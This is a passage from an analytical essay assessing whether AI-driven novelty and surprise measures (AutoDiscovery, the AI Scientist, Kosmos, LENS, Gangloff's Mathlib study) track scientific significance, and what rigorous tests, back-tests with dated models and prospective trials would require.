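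Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search, but the choice of datasets may also explain the ratings. They chose datasets linked to leading publications, so scientists had already decided that the variables were worth measuring, and any hypothesis about them might seem fairly interesting. A few deliberately dull hypotheses would have shown whether the raters could distinguish them from interesting ones, but the study apparently included none.

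The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they could have been rating hypotheses outside their own fields. They had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science, and were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. Half of them finished 20 hypotheses in 20 minutes or less. Familiarity with the subject made little difference, however, since raters who knew it well found 62% of the Bayesian-surprise hypotheses surprising.

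The printed survey records people's belief in each hypothesis but has no step that shows them the result, so "surprising" presumably means that a person's guess was wrong. Most of the model's surprises were also hypotheses that it had believed and the data then failed to support. A search for such cases will collect plausible statements that failed a test, and people would naturally guess that those statements are true.

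### When a surprise is a mistake

A plausible hypothesis can fail a test because there are too few data. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model used data from 80 people with and without dementia to test whether education changes the effect of brain damage on their last memory-test scores. It found no effect, but the statistical software warned that some of the variables might be too closely related to separate. Such a test could easily miss a real effect.

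Errors in the data can also produce surprising results. If a clerk had swapped the labels for smokers and non-smokers, the finding that smokers have healthier lungs would be very surprising but worthless. Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments from one run and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully coded, but such a check wouldn't catch swapped labels. They also warn that the models sometimes introduce variables that aren't in the dataset.

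Unexpected relationships are more likely to be flukes than expected ones, even in clean data. Suppose a test detects 80% of real relationships and wrongly reports 5% of unreal ones. If half of 1,000 proposed relationships are real, the test reports 400 real ones and 25 false ones, so 94% of its findings are correct. If only 5% are real, it reports 40 real ones and about 48 false ones. A search that rewards surprise favours relationships that are less likely to be real, so its findings have a greater need for confirmation from new data.

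As part of the case for using surprise as a guide to importance, Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shi and Evans, which found that papers with surprising combinations of content tend to have more impact. But those papers had already passed peer review, unlike AutoDiscovery's results.

### Uses since 2025

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where several of the developers work, released AutoDiscovery as an online tool in February 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May. Ai2 does not report how many of these hypotheses anyone thought worth pursuing.

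Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* presents three scientists' accounts of using the tool. Kelly Paulson, a cancer doctor, says it confirmed several known facts about melanoma and breast cancer and suggested new relationships, which her team is now testing. Fabio Favoretto, a marine ecologist, used it on more than 20 years of data from reefs in the Gulf of California. He valued having many hypotheses to evaluate, although some were "less valid" than others.

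The economist Sanchaita Hazra gives the most specific example. She had collected data on how academics edit abstracts and wanted to compare human-written and machine-written text. AutoDiscovery found that authors with doctorates edited machine-written abstracts much more than authors with lower degrees did. Hazra confirmed the result herself and included it in a peer-reviewed paper. This is good evidence that the tool can find something its user values and had not thought to look for. However, Hazra had written an earlier paper with several of the developers, so she isn't an outside judge. Ai2 also had good reason to pick satisfied users.

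Other reported findings are harder to assess. *Ai2's AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data* reports that cancer patients with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had mutations in TP53 less often than chance would predict. The two mutations might help a tumour in the same way, or cells with both might die. Oncologists found the pattern compelling. But the model had made no strong prediction about it beforehand, so the surprise reflects gaps in the model's knowledge, and a specialist would have to judge whether the field already knew of the pattern.

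In August 2026, Ai2 announced that AutoDiscovery had found a stronger immune signature in invasive lobular breast cancer, in one of the most heavily studied breast cancer datasets. GeekWire reported that Paulson's research centre has since begun using the tool on its own patient data. This is some evidence that the centre's doctors think the finding matters, but Paulson co-led the study with one of AutoDiscovery's developers. Ai2 itself says that findings need independent validation before they inform further research.

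### The AI Scientist's novelty check

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, checks ideas for novelty instead of measuring surprise. For each idea, a language model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, up to ten times, and reads the titles and abstracts of up to ten results per search. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel. The model also rates each idea for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, but Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* that these ratings had no apparent effect on what the system did next.

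Beel and colleagues, who had no part in building the AI Scientist, tested it on ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They had to choose the topic, write a working experiment for the AI Scientist to modify, and supply two example ideas. It then produced ten ideas of its own.

The check labelled all 12 ideas novel, including micro-batching, a well-known technique in which a computer processes each batch of training examples in smaller portions. Beel and colleagues knew that the two examples they supplied were not new either. One was "e-fold cross-validation", and Semantic Scholar already held papers containing that exact phrase.

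Five of the 12 experiments, including micro-batching, failed because of coding errors. The others mostly made small changes to the supplied code. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to try four values of *e* but used only one. Another paper claimed better energy efficiency because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen. The seven finished papers cost about $6 each, and the AI Scientist's own reviewer rejected all of them.

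This small test covered one topic and used GPT-4o, and the check had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials. A newer model makes the check much stricter, but not necessarily better. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* tested the check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 380 disguised papers, with the original paper always among those it could search. The check caught all 380, but it also rejected 52% of 400 ideas that researchers later published at least in part.

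### The later version and its workshop papers

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) say that the later version of the AI Scientist writes its own starting code, which a person previously had to supply, and then uses a tree search to improve the experiments. They also say that it discards ideas too similar to existing work. However, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* reports that this version never gives a final verdict on novelty, so the study had to add one to test it.

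Lu and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three reported a negative result, the kind the workshop had asked for, and received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Those scores would probably have been enough for acceptance, but Lu and colleagues withdrew the paper as planned.

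Sakana AI describes the papers as unedited, which seems accurate, but people did much of the selecting. Lu and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They chose the final three papers for their fit with the theme, correct code and proper formatting. The reviewers' scores are therefore evidence of what the system and its human selectors could achieve together, but little evidence of whether the system can recognise a good idea.

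The workshop also had a high acceptance rate, 70% compared with 32% for the main conference. Even if each of the three papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in about two times out of three. The team judged that none of the papers was good enough for the main conference, and listed naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common faults.

Lu and colleagues also report that papers improve as the underlying models do, but they scored the papers with their automated reviewer. This reviewer would have accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference rejected. Human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference made this mistake 17% of the time. The trend may well be real, but the automated reviewer is too lenient to show that any one paper is good.

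### Kosmos and its collaborators' ratings

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, has been rated for both accuracy and value. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, several programs analyse data and read papers at the same time, and record their findings in a shared summary that Kosmos uses to plan the next cycle.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The scientists found 79.4% accurate. The published percentages imply these counts:

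| Type of statement | Accurate | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |

Synthesis statements were the least accurate, which is important because they cover what a report's results mean and why anyone should care. There were only 19 of them, though, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

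Seven academic groups judged whether the findings were valuable. On average, they estimated that the work in a 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months. They rated the valuable findings from moderately to completely novel, and reported that the number of such findings rose steadily up to the twentieth cycle. This is some evidence that Kosmos doesn't run out of valuable findings as quickly as AM did. But the groups were working with the company, and some of their members co-wrote the paper. Mitchener and colleagues don't say how many worthless findings came with the valuable ones.

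The company's own estimate of the time saved, 4.1 months, is based on 15 minutes for each of about 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses. It measures effort rather than value, because it would be the same if every paper had been irrelevant.

Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by Kosmos, four of which they consider new. The other three reproduced results that people had already obtained. In one of these, Kosmos received measurements from the brains of cooled mice and found the same main change in metabolism as the original researchers. The sizes of the chemical changes matched almost perfectly, but this is less impressive because both analyses used the same data. Kosmos had to work out which change mattered, but it didn't have to find a question worth asking, because the scientists had told it to explain why cooling protects the brain.

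## How far scientists share a judgement of importance and can make it in advance

If significance depends on the observer, as the relativity thesis holds, different groups should pick out different results. If it is known only afterwards, as the hindsight thesis holds, nothing visible when a result appears should predict which results they pick. Gangloff tested both predictions in mathematics, where a program can read a theorem, its proof and everything the proof relies on.

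### Three ways to single out a theorem

The version of Mathlib that Gangloff used contains 237,115 hand-written theorems. Three records show which of them people singled out:

- *Marked*: the people who wrote a file list the theorem among its main results (3,205 theorems).
- *Listed*: the theorem is on one of four lists kept with the library, such as a list of 100 famous theorems.
- *Named*: a comment in the file calls the theorem by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

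Gangloff described each theorem by 15 features that are available as soon as it is proved. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof, the longest chain of earlier results the theorem depends on, and the range of subfields the proof draws on. Other features record how much later proofs use the theorem. Gangloff fitted a statistical model to weight the features and tested it on files left out of the fitting. The table gives the AUROC for pairs of theorems from the same subfield.

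| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 early features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Distance from the closest earlier result | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Later use | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Machine judge, given only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Early features and machine judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

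Adding later use to the early features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. The strong hindsight thesis therefore fails for these theorems, because much of what people single out is visible once there is a proof.

Novelty alone was almost useless for identifying important theorems. Surprise, measured with a language model, tended to be lower for important theorems, with the statements of listed and named theorems scoring below other statements in about 70% of pairs. The model's training data may have included the famous theorems, which would lower their scores, although Gangloff hid their names.

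### How much of the judgement is shared

To find out whether the three groups value the same things, Gangloff fitted one set of common weights to all three records and measured how much predictive signal each group lost by using them:

share = (AUROC with common weights − ½) ÷ (AUROC with own weights − ½)

For marked theorems, the common weights reach 0.758 and the group's own weights reach 0.783. Measured from 0.5, the common weights achieve 91% of the gain from the group's own weights (0.258 ÷ 0.283). This share is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

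These figures are somewhat inflated, because each group's own choices helped to set the common weights. Gangloff also ranked each group's theorems with weights learned from a single other group. The same formula gives shares of 73% to 95% for those results, which is still high.

A high share means that the groups reward similar features, but they may still choose different theorems. The published overlap implies that roughly 230 theorems are both marked and named, which is about ten times as many as chance would produce but only one in seven of the named theorems. The share also leaves out differences that no feature measures, such as one group caring about elegance when another doesn't.

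Tastes did not seem to differ between subfields such as algebra and probability. Weights fitted to a single subfield predicted choices in that subfield slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields, partly because they were based on fewer examples.

Individual mathematicians do differ in taste. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, recorded which results they chose to state in their introductions, and split each author's papers into two halves. An author's departures from the common weights in one half correlated with those in the other half at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors. Personal taste is therefore stable, but allowing for it raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

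### Other libraries and later choices

Gangloff then applied Mathlib's common weights to Metamath and HOL Light, two libraries of formal proofs built by other communities. On Metamath's version of the 100 famous theorems, the common weights scored 0.769, almost as high as weights fitted to Metamath (0.778). But Mathlib uses the same list, so the result is weak evidence about whether the two communities have the same taste. HOL Light's theorems named after people are a better test, and the common weights scored higher on them than weights fitted to HOL Light (0.749 against 0.715). They did worse than chance on Metamath's other named results, which are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law. The common weights seem to reflect a taste for substantial theorems and to miss the simple facts that everyone uses.

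Predicting later choices is closer to what a research program has to do. A model trained on Mathlib's lists as they stood at four past dates predicted later additions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and a machine judge reached 0.85 to 0.89. However, many of the additions were classics, such as Roth's theorem, that mathematicians had valued long before the lists included them.

A more demanding test used 4,244 research papers in which later authors had cited some of the numbered results but not others. The features predicted which results were cited with an AUROC of only 0.569, and the machine judge reached 0.591. The original authors' choices about what to put in the introduction and what to call a theorem rather than a lemma were the best predictor, but still a modest one, at 0.625.

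The hindsight thesis has much more support for definitions. Early features identified the main definitions in Mathlib with an AUROC of 0.609, compared with 0.677 for later use. Once Gangloff accounted for a definition's use in July 2024, its form added nothing to predictions of its later use. This exception is important because a new concept can open up a field, which one more theorem about old concepts usually doesn't do.

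The features also did poorly at distinguishing theorems from easy variations of them. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. The features identified the original fairly well when they included clues from the text before it in the file, but that text was written to lead up to the original. Without those clues, they identified it in 33% of the groups of original and variants, compared with 34% for the machine judge and 21% for random choice. When the weights were fitted without any special cases, the special case scored higher than the original 84% of the time. A search program produces many close variants, so this weakness matters more for steering the search than the high AUROCs do.

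### What a formal library leaves out

Mathlib's theorems come mostly from undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics. People chose what to include, so the theorems that nobody singled out are largely supporting lemmas rather than the worthless statements a program could generate endlessly.

The best single feature may also partly result from the judgement it is used to predict. Mathematicians often build a long chain of lemmas because they already think the theorem at the end is important. A program that builds long chains for no particular reason would score well on this feature without having judged the theorem at the end important.

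Being the main result of a file is also a much smaller achievement than changing a field. The study is a single-author preprint, and nobody appears to have repeated it yet.

### Two studies of individual taste

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, emphasise disagreement. They rewrote published papers on quantum algorithms as proposals, without the results, and asked seven researchers in the field to choose one proposal from each of 25 pairs. Their program scored the proposals on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It learned each researcher's preferences from 15 of the pairs and was tested on the other ten.

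Two of the researchers judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five, as we would expect by chance. Fan and colleagues chose these two to illustrate divergence, so other researchers may agree more. Each researcher made all their choices in one sitting, so we can't tell lasting differences in taste from passing ones.

The program's predictions suggest that the researchers differed much less. Before it learned anything about a particular researcher, the program used weights based on the verdicts of three language models, which had seen how the original papers were received. These general weights predicted the researchers' choices with 68.0% accuracy, counting confident choices more heavily. Learning individual preferences raised this to 69.3%, a gain of about one choice out of the 70 tested.

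Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more ratings from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 machine-written ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. Gu and colleagues trained a reward model on each person's ratings and tested how often it ranked two ideas in the same order as that person.

| Ratings used for training | Accuracy for PhD researcher 1 | Accuracy for PhD researcher 2 |
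|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each person's ratings predicted the other's well, with shares of 93% and 82% by Gangloff's formula, where 50% is chance. Language models' ratings predicted people's ratings much less well, and those from Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to useless. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models trained on machine ratings also received a literature review and learned from a different scoring scheme. Still, it suggests that a judgement can be shared among people, or among language models, without being shared between the two.

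Gu and colleagues also used the reward models to train idea generators. One researcher preferred ideas from their own generator to ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Either result could easily be chance. In a generator trained on Terra's ratings, removing a separate check on quality made the ideas much worse, and even Terra picked the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. A model of someone's taste can therefore rank existing ideas well and still be a poor target for training a generator.

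### Why agreement depends on the candidates

These findings are compatible, because agreement depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. Suppose that two scientists each value an idea by adding a shared judgement to a personal preference, and that both parts follow bell curves. If personal preferences have a standard deviation of 1 and the shared judgement has one of *s*, the scientists' valuations have a correlation of

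*ρ* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + 1)

and they prefer the same idea in a pair with probability ½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. In a mixed collection with *s* = 3, they agree on 86% of pairs. If someone first removes the weak ideas, so that *s* falls to 0.5, they agree on only 56%. Their tastes haven't changed, but the differences they agreed about have mostly gone.

Gangloff's comparisons resemble the mixed collection, since they set main theorems against minor lemmas. The choices of a whole community also average out much of the personal part. Fan and colleagues used papers already published and filtered, which is closer to the second case. The ideas in *TIGER* probably varied widely, because five language models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced one idea per request. The two researchers may have agreed mainly that the stronger models produced better ideas.

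A search that works well discards weak ideas early, so its final choices are the ones on which scientists are least likely to agree.

### How consistent reviewers are

Peer review offers a larger test of agreement among experts. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

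The overall rate of agreement is flattering, because most submissions are rejected and two committees will often agree on rejections by chance. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%, of them. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports that a second committee would be expected to accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted, compared with 25% if it chose at random. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on about 23%.

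The organisers of the 2014 experiment later tested whether reviewers' scores predicted citations. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that scores predicted citations poorly among the roughly 400 accepted papers. Among the 680 rejected papers that the organisers could trace to other outlets, however, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. This suggests that reviewers could recognise weak papers but could not pick out the best of the good ones.

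A narrow range of quality could explain part of this result too, since accepted papers had all passed the same test. The reviewers may also have recognised some good work that few people cited.

### The ceiling on validation

Disagreement among experts limits how well any measure can match their ratings. If two experts' ratings correlate at *r* only because they reflect a shared judgement, a perfect measure of that judgement would correlate at √*r* with either expert's ratings. With *r* = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.55, so a measure that reaches 0.5 against a single expert is close to perfect, even though 0.5 might look mediocre.

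The average of *n* experts raises the ceiling to

√(*n r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

which is 0.90 for ten experts with the same *r*. Many studies of machine-written ideas have had far fewer. The two experts who compared research questions for Sinhahajari and colleagues, for example, disagreed so often that no judge could have matched both of them closely.

Averaging ratings from more experts reduces the effect of personal taste and careless ratings, but not of mistakes that the experts share. If mathematicians in general can't foresee which definitions will prove useful, a measure could perfectly match the average ratings of a hundred of them and still give low scores to the definitions that matter most.

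## What a real test would require

The measure would pass a test that required only agreement with those hundred mathematicians. But tests can mislead in at least eight ways, and each suggests a requirement for a better test.

### Eight requirements

The labels that say which items are important must not come from the measure or from anything that shares its assumptions. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, tested a score based on the density of neighbouring papers. On test sets built without expert labels, the score reached AUROCs of 0.820 and 0.765. Liu and Zhai later gave the same score a harder test by adding all of a paper's claims to the earlier literature, either spread over many papers or gathered in one. The score should fall in both cases, and further in the second, but it followed this pattern for only 7% of papers.

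The test must also use the measure to select candidates from a large pool, because a small random sample will usually miss a rare fault in the measure that a long search would find.

Testers should plant easy variations, noise and disguised old ideas in the pool, because otherwise they may not recognise trivial novelty when the measure picks it. In *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, Arleo describes giving his novelty tool a fake paper with invented units, misapplied physics equations and no data. The tool's panel of machine judges scored it 0.70, or "moderately novel". After Arleo added a check for evidence and testable claims, the score fell to 0.40, just below the 0.45 that the tool allows a genuine literature review. Because he wrote the check after seeing the failure, a fair test needs fakes that the developer has never seen. It also needs some honest but strange papers,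 to see whether the check rejects those too.

Good writing, a popular topic or a famous laboratory can raise both the score and the label, so a test needs controls for all three. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* reports that QED, an AI reviewing tool, scored 57,455 biology preprints without information about who wrote them. Its developers compared almost 3,000 scores with the rank of the journal that later published each paper. But if a journal's editors know who the authors are, fame can still affect the label. It would be better to rewrite every item in one style, compare items from the same subfield and year, and hide the authors' names from everyone.

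A complicated measure should beat simple baselines. In Gangloff's study, the ratio of proof length to statement length alone gave about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that all 15 features gave together. Random choice is another necessary baseline, since it does well whenever most of the ideas in the pool are good.

A real test would require carrying out the ideas, because the machine proposals in the study by Si and colleagues lost their lead over human ones once researchers tried them.

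Testers must record the measure's scores and their definition of success before they know the outcome. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that later events can change how living witnesses judge the past. For example, a chemist asked today whether the Hummers method looked important in 1958 may answer differently because they know about graphene.

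Finally, a test has to follow papers long enough to capture late recognition. *PreScience* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting scientific contributions, guards against hindsight by using papers that appeared after a model's training data ended. But one of its tasks, according to Ai2, is to predict a paper's citations in its first year, which is too soon to identify papers that are recognized only much later.

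### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

The largest recent attempt to compare novelty measures with expert opinion was a prize competition, the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge. Its organisers included the University of Sussex, the research institute RAND Europe and the Metascience Unit of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. They argued that nobody had validated the existing measures at scale and across fields.

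The competition opened in September 2025. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel scientific research* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, using their own ideas of what counts as novel. Thirty teams tried to predict the ratings. The £300,000 prize went to a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany for LENS, short for "LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance".

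LENS reads a paper and some of the works it cites, then reconstructs what researchers in the field knew at the time and what was missing. It collects arguments for and against the paper's novelty and gives a score from 0 to 100. It also gives a range that, according to the peer-review newsletter Scalene (2026), predicts how widely human ratings would vary.

The announcements from Sussex and Jülich give no correlation or accuracy figure, so LENS may have come close to the experts or just closer than the other 29 entries. Ben Steyn, who co-heads the Metascience Unit, says a program can detect the experts' consensus more reliably than a given human can. This is a lower standard than it sounds. If two experts' ratings correlate at 0.3 because of a shared judgement, a program whose output correlates at 0.6 with that judgement would correlate at 0.6 × √0.3, or 0.33, with either expert's ratings.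 It would predict one expert's rating slightly better than the other expert would, despite being a mediocre guide to the consensus.

The ratings also mix novelty with significance. One of the developers says in *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026) that what matters is a work's contribution to scientific progress, and that novelty is more than dissimilarity. This may be why LENS matched the experts well, but it also means the contest can't show which of the two LENS detects. LENS might also miss a case like Tai's, because an author who doesn't know the original won't cite it.

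No author wrote these papers to score well on LENS, so the contest tested how well papers can be ranked, not what happens when scores are used to steer research. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* says that its follow-up work will consider perverse incentives. The contest could still become a much better test with little extra work if the organisers keep all 30 sets of scores, so that researchers can compare them with what has become of the papers in 2036 and 2046.

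### How the main studies compare

A dash in the table means that a study did not meet the requirement or did not report meeting it. The row for Si and colleagues refers to their execution study.

| Study | Independent labels | Strong selection | Planted items | Controls | Cheap baselines | Carried out | Scored in advance | Long follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangloff | yes | – | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly |
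| Tong and colleagues, on real papers | yes | – | – | partly | partly | yes | partly | – |
| Si and colleagues | yes | partly | – | partly | – | yes | yes | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues | yes | partly | – | partly | – | yes | – | – |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | yes | partly | – | partly | – | – | – | – |
| Liu and Zhai | not needed | – | partly | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| QED | partly | – | – | partly | – | yes | – | – |
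| Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge | yes | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | – |

The columns with the fewest entries are strong selection, planted items and long follow-up. Strong selection and planted items matter most for steering a search, and long follow-up matters most for the hindsight thesis.

### A back-test with a dated model

A back-test avoids the long wait by starting in the past. Testers could train a language model only on text from before 1931, have it rank every patent or paper from one month of 1935, and compare its ranking with what happened to those items over the next 90 years. They would need to include every item, since picking out the interesting ones would rely on hindsight.

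Suitable models now exist. Talkie, which has a cutoff of 1930, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter or Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test of whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could derive general relativity (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*). Both would test a model's ability to make discoveries. Ranking research papers is easier and closer to what a novelty measure does, but nobody seems to have published a test of that with such a model.

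The main danger is *leakage*, in which a model has information from after its cutoff. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes a live feed on the project's website, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 keeps prompting the model, Talkie, to test its knowledge. In one exchange about who was US president in 1936, Talkie named Roosevelt and three of his New Deal laws.

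Leakage can enter in several ways:

- A tester may use a current model and tell it to pretend that the year is 1930. Yakura and colleagues warn that this does not reliably remove later knowledge.
- A library may file a journal under the year it began. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their model knew about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and traced this to a volume with such a date. Most scientific papers appear in journals, so this fault is especially serious for a test about research.
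- A modern program that converts scanned pages into text may insert modern facts. Talkie's developers used older text-recognition software for this reason.
- Developers often use a modern model to teach the old one to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues limited their model's training answers to words from the historical source, plus a short list of common function words.

Measured leakage is low, but the measurements are hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues tested Talkie on 1,025 events from after 1930 and found real knowledge of 0.9% of them. But they found such knowledge of only 53.3% of the earlier events, and the best version of their own 1913 model reached only about 20%. Since the tests didn't find knowledge of many events the models were expected to cover, they may also have missed some knowledge of later events.

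Even slight leakage from later documents could spoil a back-test, because those documents mostly discuss the discoveries that turned out to matter. Suppose that 10 of 100 papers became important and a model has no foresight, so its AUROC should be 0.5. If the model learns of two of the ten from leaked text and ranks them first, its AUROC rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The machine judge scored about the same when Gangloff had it predict which results later authors would cite.

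One way to estimate the effect of hindsight is to compare models that differ almost only in their training cutoffs. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. Testers could have the 2000 and 2010 models rank the same papers from 2001. If the 2010 model did much better, the gap would show roughly how much ten years of hindsight helps.

A failed back-test of the 1913 model would not be very informative. The model answered 27.9% of the harder questions correctly in a test of grade-school science, where guessing would get about 25%. If it failed to identify an important physics paper, that might only reflect how weak it is at science. Citation scores and compression programs avoid much of this problem because they need only a correctly dated copy of the earlier literature.

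### Forecasts and a prospective trial

Teams have already registered forecasts on a related question, whether published claims will replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that the forecasts separated successes from failures better than before, but the two groups still overlapped heavily. Claims that failed had received overly high scores. The third round had only 41 claims, and the Center for Open Science suspects that the teams expected too many successes because more claims had replicated in earlier rounds. The contest shows that organisers can run such forecasts, but a claim can replicate without being important.

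UKRI plans to compare AI assessments of past grant applications with the decisions people made. This will measure how closely the AI agrees with the funder's panels, but it can't show whether the AI would have chosen better, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved.

A prospective trial would show whether a computational measure of novelty tracks scientific significance. A funder would collect 2,000 proposals, rewrite them in a common style, and add some fake ones. The measure, a panel of experts and a lottery would each choose 200. The funder would count the fakes in each group and replace them with the next choices. If two methods chose the same proposal, the funder would pay for it once and count it in both groups. Neither the researchers doing the work nor the reviewers who later judge whether it succeeded would know which method chose the project.

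The number of projects depends on how large a difference the trial needs to detect. If the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that if two groups were really equal, the trial would wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Suppose that 20% of the measure's projects succeed and 10% of the lottery's do. Then

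*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196

or about 200 projects per group. Comparing all three pairs of groups, with a 5% risk of any false alarm, would raise this to about 260.

Smaller differences take many more projects to detect. Distinguishing a 12% success rate from a 10% one would take about 3,800 projects per group, so a trial with 200 could easily miss a modest but useful improvement. Distinguishing 2% from 1% would take about 2,300, which makes it impractical to count only major breakthroughs as successes. A trial of 600 projects might be feasible in computer science. Researchers in the execution study spent 103 hours per idea, and at that rate 600 projects would take about 34 working years in total, shared among hundreds of people.

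Choosing 200 proposals from 2,000 is still light selection. A measure could score 200,000 proposals, which is more than experts could read. If the 2,000 were a random sample from 200,000 machine-written proposals, the funder could add a fourth group containing the 200 highest-scoring proposals from the full collection. These would be the top 0.1% instead of the top 10%.

The lottery group would remain useful long after the first results. Its projects are a random sample, so they include ideas that both the experts and the measure would have rejected. Reviewers could reassess the projects after ten and thirty years. Other researchers could use the outcomes to test new measures, as long as they guarded against leakage.

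### Results that would count against each position

Schmidhuber's position would be weaker if a learner already trained on the literature chose projects by expected compression progress and they turned out no better than those picked by the lottery. If its projects instead revealed new regularities that no scientist wanted, the formula would have identified something to learn, as intended, but failed as a guide to significance.

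If trained models can judge importance, a machine judge should beat the lottery even when every proposal has the same style and no names. If its advantage disappeared under those controls, it had probably been responding to presentation or fame. A back-test could also provide evidence against this ability if a capable dated model ranked routine papers well but put the ones that later became classics near the bottom.

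Anyone who expects every measure to drift should predict that the highest-scoring proposals from a pool of 200,000 will do worse than those from a pool of 2,000. If they do equally well or better, the prediction is wrong for that measure at that level of selection. A tougher test would run a search in which each round builds on the winners of the last, and check whether the success rate falls.

The relativity thesis would be hard to defend if reviewers from unrelated fields consistently named the same projects as important and a single score predicted all their verdicts. The strong hindsight thesis would be false if scores from the first day predicted importance thirty years later better than chance. Even the weaker version would be much less convincing if those scores predicted the thirty-year verdicts as accurately as they predicted the first reviews.
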